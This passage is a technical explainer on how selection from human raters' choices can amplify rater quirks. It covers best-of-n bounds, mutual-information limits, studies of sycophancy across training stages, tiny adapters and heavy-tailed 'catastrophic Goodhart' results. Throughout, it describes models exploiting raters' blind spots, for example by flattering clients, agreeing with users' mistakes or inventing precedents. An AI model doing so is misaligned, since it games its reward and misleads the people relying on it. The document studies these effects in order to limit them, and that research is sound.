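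This I measures information about the particular rater's scores, whereas the 0.19 bits conveyed by the rater who is right 75% of the time are about which memo is better. If 75% of the pool picks the better memo, I can be anywhere from zero to 0.81 bits. It is zero if all raters would agree on each memo's score and the wrong picks are slips, such as clicking the wrong button. It is 0.81 bits if everyone picks the memo they score higher, and with the same 10-point spread the bound is then 10.6 points, close to the ceiling of 11.8. Both quantities are zero for a rater who tosses a coin, because the developer learns nothing from such a rater and the rater cannot reward a quirk.

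A developer can lower the bound by reducing σ or I. Averaging the scores of k independent raters divides σ by √k, so using 25 raters cuts σ to a fifth. Randomizing the choice lowers I. If the developer picks at random among a rater's ten favourites out of 640 memos, as in the batch version of the quantilizer, I is at most ln 640 − ln 10 = ln 64. Russo and Zou also tested a randomized rule under which an estimate's chance of selection grows exponentially with its value. In their simulations, this rule reduced bias but was less accurate than picking the highest values when the good estimates stood out only moderately.

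*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) uses related mathematics to describe human feedback as a channel. A person forms a judgment based on what they want, then expresses it as a label, and information can be lost at both stages. If a person might want any of 1,024 equally likely things and the feedback conveys 4 bits about which one, Fano's inequality implies that a system relying on that feedback must guess wrong at least half the time. Cao argues that once a system has extracted the useful signal, further optimization tends to fit regularities in the feedback itself, and he links this to reports of models that flatter their users.

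### Quirks that every rater shares

Such regularities are a problem for applying the statistical result to raters, because Russo and Zou's theorem limits only the gap between the sampled rater and the pool. A rater's score can be modeled as the sum of the memo's real quality, the effect of quirks shared by the whole pool, the effect of that person's own quirks, and momentary noise. The theorem covers the last two but not the shared quirks, because those are part of the pool average μ, which is used as the true value in the theorem.

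If every rater in the pool adds eight points for padding, a fresh rater will add them too. In the extreme case where every rater always picks the longer memo, the choice is perfectly predictable, so I is zero. The bound then correctly implies that no rater overrates the winner compared with the pool, even though selection still favours longer memos. The information count also misses the invented precedent that no rater catches.

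The cap protects against rare exploits, whether they would fool one rater or all of them. The information count can help with common quirks, for which the cap's bound is useless, but only if raters differ in those quirks.

Whether raters share a quirk depends on who is in the pool. If a company hires only people paid by the task, they may all tend to skim, and skimming then counts as part of the truth in the theorem. If half the raters are lawyers who read every line, skimming becomes a difference between raters, and the theorem covers it. A developer can therefore bring more quirks under the bound by recruiting more varied raters.

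Some quirks are probably widely shared. In Yang and colleagues' test of length bias, support for the stronger memos fell across all the lawyers combined. To the extent that length caused the drop, the lawyers must have leaned the same way, since opposite tastes would have cancelled out.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual assumption that each label is a noisy sample of one stable target, so the noise averages out with enough labels. It suggests that some of the disagreement between labels may instead come from shifts in the raters' own state. If such a shift affects many raters at once, for example because everyone is tired at the end of the day, adding more raters who work at that time will not remove its effect.

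Filtering the data by information doesn't solve this either. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes a reward model that discards features of an answer irrelevant to people's preferences. This can remove accidental patterns, but a quirk that everyone shares predicts preferences, so the filter would presumably keep it.

### What panels and held-out raters can detect

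When several people judge the same candidates, their individual quirks show up as disagreement, and a majority vote or an average reduces the effect of those quirks. This helps less when the judges' errors are more correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies a formula from survey statistics. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth k/(1+(k−1)r) independent votes, which levels off at 1/r as judges are added.

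Kohli tested nine AI models on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. On the main dataset, the nine models' votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly estimates that ten AI judges are equivalent to 3.51 independent ones.

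People did better, with Kohli estimating that ten human answers were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. By the same formula, even a huge human panel would be worth only about 6 to 12 votes. Part of this correlation arises because some questions are harder than others. The estimate also leaves out any mistake that most people make, because the majority answer counts as correct by definition.

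Rater panels are usually small. In simulations based on datasets of toxicity and safety ratings, *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) found that one to five raters per item is often too few. Capturing the range of opinion often took more than ten. For checking a model against the majority vote, however, it was generally better to spend the money on more items than on more raters per item.

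A more direct test is to train on some raters' judgments and evaluate on those of other, held-out raters. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that using the same group for both is "perilous", since training rewards the model for exploiting peculiarities of the labelling process. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI researchers split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy differed by only about three percentage points between the training raters and the held-out raters. Individual quirks therefore seem to have had little influence on those reward models, although the held-out raters came from the same pool and would have shared any quirks common to it.

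Fresh raters can also measure selection bias without information theory. One rater scores a batch and picks a winner, then a second rater from the same pool scores the winner without knowing the first score. The average drop between the two scores is the bias that Russo and Zou's theorem bounds.

Consistency alone is weak evidence that the raters are right. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a person who reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every test of consistency while measuring something other than what the developer intended. A test with held-out raters would also miss this misreading if they shared it. To find it, the developer needs evidence from outside the rater pool, such as a check that a cited case exists, pairs altered in one known respect, or experiments designed to mislead raters.

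### Why the information is hard to measure

The theorem uses the mutual information between a choice and the scores behind it, but raters who only choose never reveal their scores. The entropy of the choice is an upper limit on this mutual information, and a developer could estimate that entropy by showing the same candidates to many raters. Most preference data doesn't allow this because it records only one label per pair, which can't distinguish a pair on which all raters agree from one that divides them evenly.

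One way around this is to use a model that predicts raters' choices. Its average log-loss, the average of log2(1/p) where p is the probability it gave to the choice actually made, is an upper limit on the average entropy of the choices, and therefore on I. Current predictions are too poor for this to help much. The reward model in *PEBS* (2026) learned from 1,113 PRISM participants and then predicted the choices of 278 others with 64% accuracy. A model that gave each prediction a probability of 64% and was right that often would have a log-loss of 0.94 bits. The ceiling for a pair is one bit, so the bound on bias would fall only from 1.18σ to 1.14σ. The real I may be much lower, but we can't tell from such data.

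Totals are even harder to measure, because the information can add up over successive judgments. McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that any method giving a reliable lower limit on mutual information, whatever the underlying distribution, will almost never give a limit above 2 ln N + 5 nats from N samples. With a million samples, such a method can therefore certify at most about 33 nats, or 47 bits. This hardly matters for one choice among 64 candidates, which involves at most six bits. But if a model had picked up several hundred bits about its raters' peculiarities over a training run, no method of this kind could prove it from any realistic amount of data.

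## The case that a few bits can be enough

People who rely on a cap on candidates or a bound on information take a small number of bits as reassuring. Sceptics doubt this for three reasons. First, selection multiplies the rate at which a model already produces exploits, and that rate may be high. Second, the count starts from the model that writes the candidates, so it leaves out what that model learned about pleasing people in earlier training. Third, a few bits may be enough to trigger a complicated behaviour the model already has.

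### When exploits are common

The np bound gives strong protection when p, the chance that a single candidate is an exploit, is one in a million. Suppose instead that 5% of a model's legal memos endorse the client's mistaken reading of a contract. If the rater shares the mistake and prefers such a memo to any other, the rater picks one about 19% of the time from four independent candidates and about 96% of the time from 64.

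| Candidates (n) | p = one in a million | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0002% | 2% | 10% | 64% |
| 4 | 0.0004% | 4% | 19% | 87% |
| 16 | 0.0016% | 15% | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 64 | 0.0064% | 47% | 96% | over 99.9% |

If 5% of outputs exploit the rater, guaranteeing that the selected output is one of them takes log2 20, or about 4.3 bits, of selection. Choosing one of 64 candidates can supply up to 6 bits. With only 14 candidates, the rater already has a better than even chance of seeing at least one exploit.

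These figures assume that exploits beat every other output, and many quirks are weaker than that. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact formula for how best-of-n changes the share of outputs with any given feature:

new share − old share = n · Cov(g, U^(n−1))

Here g is 1 for outputs with the feature and 0 for the rest, U is the fraction of the base distribution that scores no higher than the output, and the covariance is over the base distribution. If scores never tie, selection therefore multiplies the share of exploits by n times the average of U^(n−1) among them. When the exploits fill the top 5% of the ranking, the formula gives the 19% and 96% above. When they are spread evenly across the top half, the factor is 2(1 − 2^(−n)), which never reaches 2, so their share rises from 5% to 7.5% with two candidates and stays below 10% however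 many the rater sees. The sceptics' example therefore works only if the quirk is both common and strong.

Shapira and colleagues looked for such a quirk in *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong belief to each, and had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models then scored the answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Best-of-n selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Because reward models did the scoring, the result is only indirect evidence of what raters would choose. But it suggests that an average over all prompts can hide a strong quirk on a third of them.

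### The same output against different baselines

Suppose a newly pretrained model opens one memo in 1,024 by praising the client's plan. The developer fine-tunes the model on sample memos by courteous lawyers, and the share rises to one in eight. A round of training on raters' choices raises it to one in two, and after a second round every memo opens with this praise.

| Model that writes the candidates | Share of memos with the opening | Bits needed to guarantee it | Chance that four candidates include one |
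|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 0.4% |
| After fine-tuning on sample memos | 1 in 8 | 3 | 41% |
| After one round of raters' choices | 1 in 2 | 1 | 94% |
| After two rounds | all | 0 | 100% |

The memo's flattering opening may be word for word the same at every stage. It reflects ten bits of optimization when measured against the pretrained model (seven from fine-tuning, two from the first round of choices and one from the second), but none when measured against the final model. A developer who asks a rater to choose between two memos from the final model can truthfully report that the choice added no bits of flattery, because both memos flatter the client.

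A developer applying Yudkowsky's measure to a language model can choose the default from a series of models. The base distribution seemed the natural choice, but in this example the current model is the most convenient one, and it gives the lowest count.

The wording of a request also shifts the baseline. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence endorsing a wrong option. In the released versions of three model families (OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral), an endorsement from the user or a professor raised the log-odds of that option by two to four nats more than a bare mention of it did. Without any selection by a rater, the endorsement produced a shift of 2.9 to 5.8 bits, about what a choice among 7 to 55 candidates could produce.

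### Candidates already shaped to please

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested whether preference training causes sycophancy, as people often claim. They used SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers publish a version of the model from each stage of training. The main stages are pretraining on text, supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, another how often it agreed with a user's stated opinions, and a third how often it flattered people who asked for personal advice.

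The pretrained models already had scores between 41% and 78%. After supervised fine-tuning, each model's score on every test was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. A rater who likes agreement would therefore start with a p far above 5% on prompts like these. However, a model that picked sides at random would score 50% on the opinion test. The tests are also designed to provoke sycophancy, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

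Yao and colleagues agree that some of the behaviour comes from pretraining, but they trace another part to later stages. They compared 13 versions of models from five lineages. Every pretrained model gave more weight to a claim in the prompt when a professor made it than when an unreliable stranger did, and later training mostly preserved that order. But when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every later version gave up correct answers more often than its pretrained ancestor. In the Tülu 3 lineage, the model gave way most after supervised fine-tuning and less after preference training.

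The two studies conflict on how pretrained models respond to objections. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that these models abandoned correct answers 59% to 78% of the time, more often than after supervised fine-tuning. The difference may come from the methods. In the study by Yang, Zehr and colleagues, models wrote free text and faced four increasingly forceful rebuttals, and another language model graded the replies. Yao and colleagues used one short objection and read the probabilities of the answer letters directly. The evidence that pretraining teaches models to defer to a suggested answer is more consistent. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which this deference appeared within the first few billion tokens of pretraining (a token is a word or part of one).

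Human approval can also influence a model unnoticed through supervised fine-tuning. Yang, Zehr and colleagues note that frontier models wrote much of the fine-tuning data for the models they studied, and those frontier models had gone through preference training. A developer can therefore inherit the results of other companies' rater judgments without collecting any.

### How little information a reward supplies

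The sceptics' third argument starts from the observation that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information, which seems to help their opponents. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the figures in Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, a model predicts each token of a text and then sees the correct one. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, seeing the correct token provides at most about 16 bits of information. It provides about 11 bits to a model that knows only how common each token is, and about 3 bits late in training, when the model predicts most tokens well.

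In reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail tasks, the model writes an entire answer before it receives a reward that carries at most one bit of information. DeepSeek-R1 used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, so it would receive less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. On a task that takes a million tokens, the model would receive at most one bit for the whole million.

The reward carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in 100 attempts, the reward carries an average of 0.08 bits per attempt, because failure is nearly certain. Seeing the correct answer would give the same model log2 100, or 6.6 bits. At a success rate of one in 100,000, the reward carries 0.0002 bits and the correct answer carries 16.6.

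A rater's judgment also supplies little information. Picking one of two 2,000-token memos supplies at most one bit, while pretraining on one of them would supply about 6,000 at Ord's late-training rate. But the number of bits doesn't measure their influence. Ord credits reinforcement learning with large gains in competition mathematics and software engineering, even though its rewards supply few bits to a model that has already read trillions of tokens. He suggests that it deepens the abilities developers train for but adds little breadth, and he warns that some bits are worth far more than others.

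A few bits of reward may be enough because they bear directly on the goal. Most of the 6,000 bits in a memo concern its wording, such as whether the author wrote "however" or "but", and have little to do with whether the advice is sound. A reward concerns only whether the answer succeeded. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes how training can extract this signal by having the model write several fresh answers to each problem. Features that go with success keep earning rewards, so their effects accumulate. Accidental features appear about equally in good and bad answers, so their effects cancel out. Supervised fine-tuning has no reward to tell the two kinds of feature apart, so the model has to learn both.

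This weakens the argument that a low bit count protects against quirks. Each bit from a rater directly reflects what the rater prefers, including any preference for padding.

A behaviour can also be complicated without being rare, and the number of bits needed to guarantee it depends only on how often the model produces the whole behaviour. One example is a memo of 100 sentences that flatters the client in every sentence. If each sentence independently had an even chance of being flattering, such a memo would appear once in 2^100 attempts, and guaranteeing one would take 100 bits. But if the model writes one memo in 64 in an ingratiating style from start to finish, six bits are enough. The second case is more realistic, because language models learn from authors who mostly keep to one manner throughout a text.

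### Experiments on very small updates

If a useful behaviour is already in a model, a tiny change to the model should be able to bring it out. Morris and colleagues tested this with *adapters*, small sets of new parameters that adjust a model while its original parameters stay fixed. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), trains millions of parameters on a model with several billion. Their version, TinyLoRA, can train as few as one. It changes each weight matrix W as follows:

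W′ = W + U S (v_1·P_1 + … + v_u·P_u) V^T

The matrices U, S and V come from a decomposition of W that keeps only its strongest directions. The P matrices are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v_1 to v_u, which many layers can share.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, 7,500 math word problems, using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that draws several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Before this training, the model solved 76% of the test problems. Training 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, raised that to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Training even one parameter added about four points. Supervised fine-tuning of the same adapters reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

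The method also worked on harder problems. Across six mathematics tests, training 13 parameters raised the model's average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training 196 raised it to 53.2%. Training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%, so training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the gain from training them all. However, the model's GSM8K score before this training was 88.2% in these experiments and 76% in the first set, which suggests that part of the first result came from details such as answer format.

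In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) had earlier matched full reinforcement learning on mathematics by training one vector per layer. These vectors add about 0.0016% to the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and needed only a change of style, perhaps toward longer answers. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. All the tests were in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so the results may not carry over to writing that people have to judge.

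Finding a change can also take more bits than describing it. Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each can hold at most 208 bits. To find good values for them, the developers sampled four answers to each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes over the data, which produced 90,000 rewards of up to one bit each. The experiment therefore shows that a small update can hold a large improvement in behaviour, but not whether the developers could have found that update with only a small number of judgments.

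Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much of its nominal size an adapter can fill through training. They trained adapters to memorize random sequences, which contain no patterns to exploit, and counted how many bits shorter the sequences became when encoded with the trained model. LoRA adapters on a small model stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter. At that rate, 13 parameters would hold only 26 to 44 bits, although Tan and colleagues did not test adapters that small. They estimate that a typical adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model can hold about 80 million bits, so storage is no obstacle at ordinary sizes.

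They then compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on three-digit addition, using a 2.2-million-parameter adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Both methods raised accuracy from 77% to about 94%. The supervised adapter stored roughly 193 bits of information about its 2,000 training examples beyond what addition in general required, while the GRPO adapter stored roughly 57.

In another test, Tan and colleagues planted secrets in the training data, such as a random two-digit code for a named user. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits in these codes. GRPO stored none, because the model had to guess a code before it could earn a reward for it. Even for codes that appeared 64 times in the data, at most ten of the model's 1,536 guesses were right. This limits the sceptics' third argument. Rewards are very efficient at strengthening what a model already does but poor at teaching it something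 it almost never produces.

The most direct evidence about pleasing people comes from Yang, Zehr and colleagues. They recorded a model's internal activations on 450 pairs of replies, one agreeing with the user and one disagreeing, and averaged the differences between paired replies to get a *steering vector*, a direction they could add to the activations while the model wrote. They tested it on 20 new prompts containing plausible but misguided beliefs, and another language model rated the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. Adding the vector raised the average rating from 23.0 to 49.5 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3, and the replies stayed coherent. In OLMo 3 the average hardly changed, from 27.2 to 28.0. Once a developer has the vector, a single number sets how strongly to apply it, so in two of the three models that number controls much of a behaviour that raters may reward.

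### What defenders can reply

One reply is to audit the base distribution, which works well for the common exploits in the sceptics' first argument because they are easy to count. Checking 400 memos is enough to estimate a 5% rate to within about two percentage points, whereas ruling out a one-in-a-million exploit takes about three million memos. The audit has to use the current model, and it doesn't help with quirks that the auditor shares.

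Shapira and colleagues' analysis also supports auditing. Under a KL penalty, the change in an exploit's share is proportional to p(1−p), so a given advantage in score has less effect when exploits are rare. If that advantage multiplies the weight of an exploit by ten relative to other outputs, the share rises from 5% to 34%, or from one in a million to about one in 100,000. (A rare exploit with an extreme score can still take over, as in the earlier example of a KL penalty.)

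An audit that finds a high rate shows that the bound is useless, and the developer then needs another remedy. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of answers that agree with a user's mistake. The smallest sufficient penalty is

λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m_1/m_0))

where β is the strength of optimization, and m_1 and m_0 are the average values of e^(β·score) for agreeing and correcting answers. With β = 1 and a weight ratio of ten, λ is 2.3. The penalty holds agreement at its rate in the base model while otherwise changing the trained model as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. It requires a reliable detector of agreement, and they warn that training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

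Another reply is to select only from models that nobody has trained on human approval. Evidence on training stages weakens this reply considerably. Pretrained models already defer to claims in the prompt, and fine-tuning data may come from models trained on approval. Agreement with users can also rise in later stages that don't use human judgments. Yang, Zehr and colleagues found that OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during its last stage, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, after rising only 2.2 points during preference training.

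A narrower version of this reply is more plausible. A model that has never been trained on a company's raters' judgments, directly or through another model's output, has not been selected to exploit those raters' particular blind spots. It should produce exploits about as often as its training text contains them. Unusual exploits, such as a fabricated precedent in exactly the form that the raters fail to check, would therefore be rare, but ordinary flattery would not.

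The strongest reply is to treat the count of bits as a limit on *added* risk. Choosing among four candidates can at most quadruple the rate of any exploit, whatever the rate was before and however the model acquired the exploit. None of the sceptics' arguments refutes this limit, which applies to complicated behaviours as well as simple ones. If the model produces a complicated behaviour once in a million outputs, a choice among 64 candidates will seldom select it, but if the model produces it once in 64 outputs, the same choice can select it 63% of the time.

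If we accept this reply, the number of bits no longer measures how safe the result is. Shapira and colleagues' penalty has the same limitation, since a model that agreed with 40% of users' mistakes before training may still agree with 40% afterwards. To limit total risk, a developer needs to know both the rate of exploits in the current model and the number of candidates.

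## How large an error a given number of bits can produce

A cap on the number of candidates limits how often selection picks a rare exploit, but not how much damage the exploit does. A bad memo may waste an hour of a lawyer's time or lose the client's case. Whether a few bits of selection raise the average error slightly or enormously depends mainly on the *tail* of the error distribution, that is, how common very large errors are.

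### Light and heavy tails

The chance of exceeding a value x falls at least exponentially as x grows in a *light-tailed* distribution, and more slowly than any exponential in a *heavy-tailed* one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) formally defines a variable X as heavy-tailed if e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t above zero.

The normal distribution has a light tail. The Pareto distribution is a standard example of a heavy tail. With a tail exponent of 2 and a minimum of 1, it exceeds x with probability 1/x², so the chance of a value above 5 is 4% and the chance of a value above 10 is 1%. For a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance is one in 3.5 million for a value above 5 and about one in 10^23 for a value above 10.

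A rater's score is the sum of quality and error. If these are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, a very high score probably means that both are large. If they are independent but heavy-tailed, a single extreme value of one or the other probably accounts for almost all of the score.

### The square-root bound

Mroueh gives a limit on how far selection can raise an average score when the tail is at least as light as a normal distribution's. The exact condition, called *sub-Gaussian*, is that the logarithm of the average of e^(λ(score − mean)) never exceeds λ²σ²/2, whatever the value of λ. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets it with equality. Under this condition,

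average score after selection − average score before ≤ σ · √(2·KL)

with the KL divergence in nats. The proof is short:

1. For any function h of the output, the average of h after selection is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^h before selection. This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality.
2. Let h be λ times the score's distance from its old average. The condition on the tail then gives λ · gain ≤ KL + λ²σ²/2.
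3. Divide by λ and choose the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2·KL)/σ. The two terms are then equal and add up to σ√(2·KL).

Russo and Zou's bound on selection bias rests on the same inequality.

For best-of-64, the KL divergence is 3.17 nats, so the average score can rise by at most 2.52σ. If scores are normal, it rises by 2.34σ. With 1,024 candidates, the limit is 3.44σ and the gain for normal scores is 3.25σ. Doubling the maximum gain takes four times as many bits. Mroueh points out that a better training method cannot exceed this limit, because it depends only on the KL divergence and the tail of the original scores.

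The limit is looser for fatter tails. For a class of distributions that includes the exponential, Mroueh's bound has an extra term, c·KL, where c measures how slowly the tail falls, so the gain can grow in proportion to the number of bits.

### How selection divides between quality and a quirk

The bound applies to the whole score, so a developer can't use it to work out how much of the gain is real. Suppose the score is the sum of a memo's quality and the effect of a quirk, which are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The variances add up to 1.25, so the score has a standard deviation of 1.12, and the highest-scoring of 64 memos scores 2.62 on average.

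When a score is the sum of independent normal variables, each variable's expected share of a high score equals its share of the variance. Quality accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance, and the quirk for 20%. The winner is therefore about 2.1 standard deviations better than average in quality, and the quirk inflates its score by about 0.5. Without the quirk, the same selection would have raised quality by 2.34, so the quirk reduces the gain by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

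The 80–20 split stays the same however strong the selection is. With 1,024 candidates, quality rises by 2.9 and the quirk contributes 0.7. Even a quirk twice as variable as quality would only slow the improvement in quality. It would account for 80% of the gain in score, but the highest-scoring of 64 memos would still be 1.05 better than average.

### The same selection with a heavy tail

Suppose selection acts only on an error that follows the Pareto distribution above. Its mean is 2, but the expected largest of 64 draws is about 14. The variance is infinite, so the square-root bound gives no limit. The table compares the expected largest value for four distributions. The "squared exponential" is the square of an exponential variable with mean 1 and also has a heavy tail.

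| Candidates (n) | Normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | Exponential (mean 1) | Squared exponential (mean 2) | Pareto (mean 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.1 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.4 | 13.0 | 7.1 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 4.7 | 24.1 | 14.2 |
| 1,024 | 3.25 | 7.5 | 58.0 | 56.7 |

Each doubling of n eventually adds about 0.7 to the largest value for the exponential, and adds less and less for the normal. For the Pareto, each doubling multiplies the largest value by about 1.4, so the error grows exponentially with the number of bits.

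The Pareto has the heaviest tail of the four, but the squared exponential produces larger errors up to about 1,000 candidates, far more than the 64 a developer might compare. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* shows that the maximum for distributions like the squared exponential grows as a power of ln n, here the square, which eventually falls behind the Pareto's √n. At practical values of n, the size of moderately rare errors can matter more than the formal class of the tail.

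When the error is heavy-tailed, selection also favors error over quality. Consider a score that adds the Pareto error to a normally distributed quality with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 64 memos then has an average quality of only about 0.4 and an average error of about 14. With 1,024 memos, the average quality drops to about 0.08, because the highest scores go to memos with very large errors and ordinary quality.

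### What Kwa and colleagues proved

The clearest results on heavy tails concern KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean, any target M and any ε above zero, there is another distribution with a mean above M whose KL divergence from the first is below ε. The expected score can therefore rise without limit at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the tail is light, a limit on KL divergence also limits the mean, and the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

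The proof shifts a small amount of probability to high scores, so that scores above a threshold t have probability c/t. The average score rises by at least about c, because a share c/t of the outputs now scores above t. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/P(X > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises. With a normal tail, the logarithm grows like t²/2, so the divergence goes to infinity.

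In the Pareto example, errors above one million have a probability of one in 10^12. If training raises that probability to one in 10,000, the average error goes from 2 to about 202, because Pareto errors above one million average two million. The KL divergence is 0.0025 bits. Best-of-two has a KL divergence about 110 times as large but raises the average error only to 2.7.

Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models whose score depends only on the finished text. If quality is light-tailed and error makes the score heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high expected scores and almost no KL divergence from the base model, but their average quality is no better than the base model's. The researchers call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

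The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues say that whether training finds them depends on how it unfolds. They are more worried about developers who hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. In their toy model, a system can vary the quality of its answers, how often it cheats, and how extreme the cheating is. Once the expected score is large, the most efficient way to make the cheating more extreme within that target is to let quality fall back toward the base model's. They think quality would likely end up near where it started.

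#### When further optimization still helps

The result for light tails is more hopeful. If quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then the average quality of the optimal policy provably grows without limit as the developer weakens the KL penalty toward zero.

The form of the optimal policy shows why. It multiplies an output's probability by e^(score/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. Since the score is quality plus error, this factor equals e^(quality/β) times e^(error/β). If the two are independent, the factors act separately, and quality improves exactly as it would if the error didn't exist. Part of the KL divergence goes to the error, but none of the quality is lost. (The argument needs tails lighter than every exponential. With an exponential tail, the average of e^(score/β) becomes infinite once β is small enough, and no optimal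 policy exists.)

Kwa and colleagues prove a similar pair of results for a developer who discards every output that scores below a cutoff. As the cutoff rises, average quality grows without limit if the independent error's tail is lighter than every exponential and quality has no upper limit. Average quality instead returns to the base model's average if the error has a suitably regular heavy tail and quality has a much lighter one. An exponential error gives a result between these two, and if its mean is 1 and quality is normal with standard deviation 1, average quality levels off at 1.

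Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker versions of it fail. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Scores are perfectly accurate for outputs more than one standard deviation from average, good or bad. For ordinary outputs, they include a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. This error has a light tail, and at every level of quality it averages zero. But a score of 10 almost always belongs to an ordinary output with an error of at least nine, which is 4.5 standard deviations, because genuine quality of 10 would be ten standard deviations above average. However high the cutoff, average quality approaches 1 and stops there. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but very high scores favour the best of the ordinary outputs.)

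Raters could easily make errors of this kind. A lawyer may immediately recognize a brilliant or hopeless memo and still misjudge the many in between. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality explains why experiments have found true quality falling even though reward models seem to have light tails.

### Why a fixed n still limits the expected error

Best-of-n can't raise the probability of very large errors as much as the proof does. The proof raises the probability of an error above a million from one in 10^12 to one in 10,000, a factor of 100 million, whereas choosing among 64 candidates can raise it by a factor of at most 64. By the n-fold bound, errors with a mean of 2 can therefore average at most 128 after selection among 64. The actual average is only 14 because the selected candidate has at most the largest of the 64 errors, while the bound allows for their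 sum.

The n-fold bound requires only a finite mean, so it holds even for distributions with infinite variance. It fails for a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 or less, where the expected error is infinite even before selection. The bound can also be finite but uncomfortably high. If the exponent is 1.1, the mean is 11, and the bound for 64 candidates is 704.

A small KL divergence gives no such limit, because it is an average and can stay small even when a few rare outputs become enormously more likely. This hardly matters when errors are frequent and mild, but if they have a heavy tail, those few outputs can determine the average error.

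### What tails reward models have

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's texts were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but Kwa and colleagues give these less weight because nobody trains a model that starts from random tokens.

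Sampling seldom reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched directly for sequences with high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts. Llama's probability of generating it is only about e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02. Catastrophic Goodhart is the opposite case, in which a small KL divergence produces a large rise in score.

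The 2024 evidence is limited because the tests measured scores rather than errors. A score can have a light tail even when its quality and error components both have heavy tails, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. A sample of 16,000 texts would also probably miss an exploit that appears once in a million outputs.

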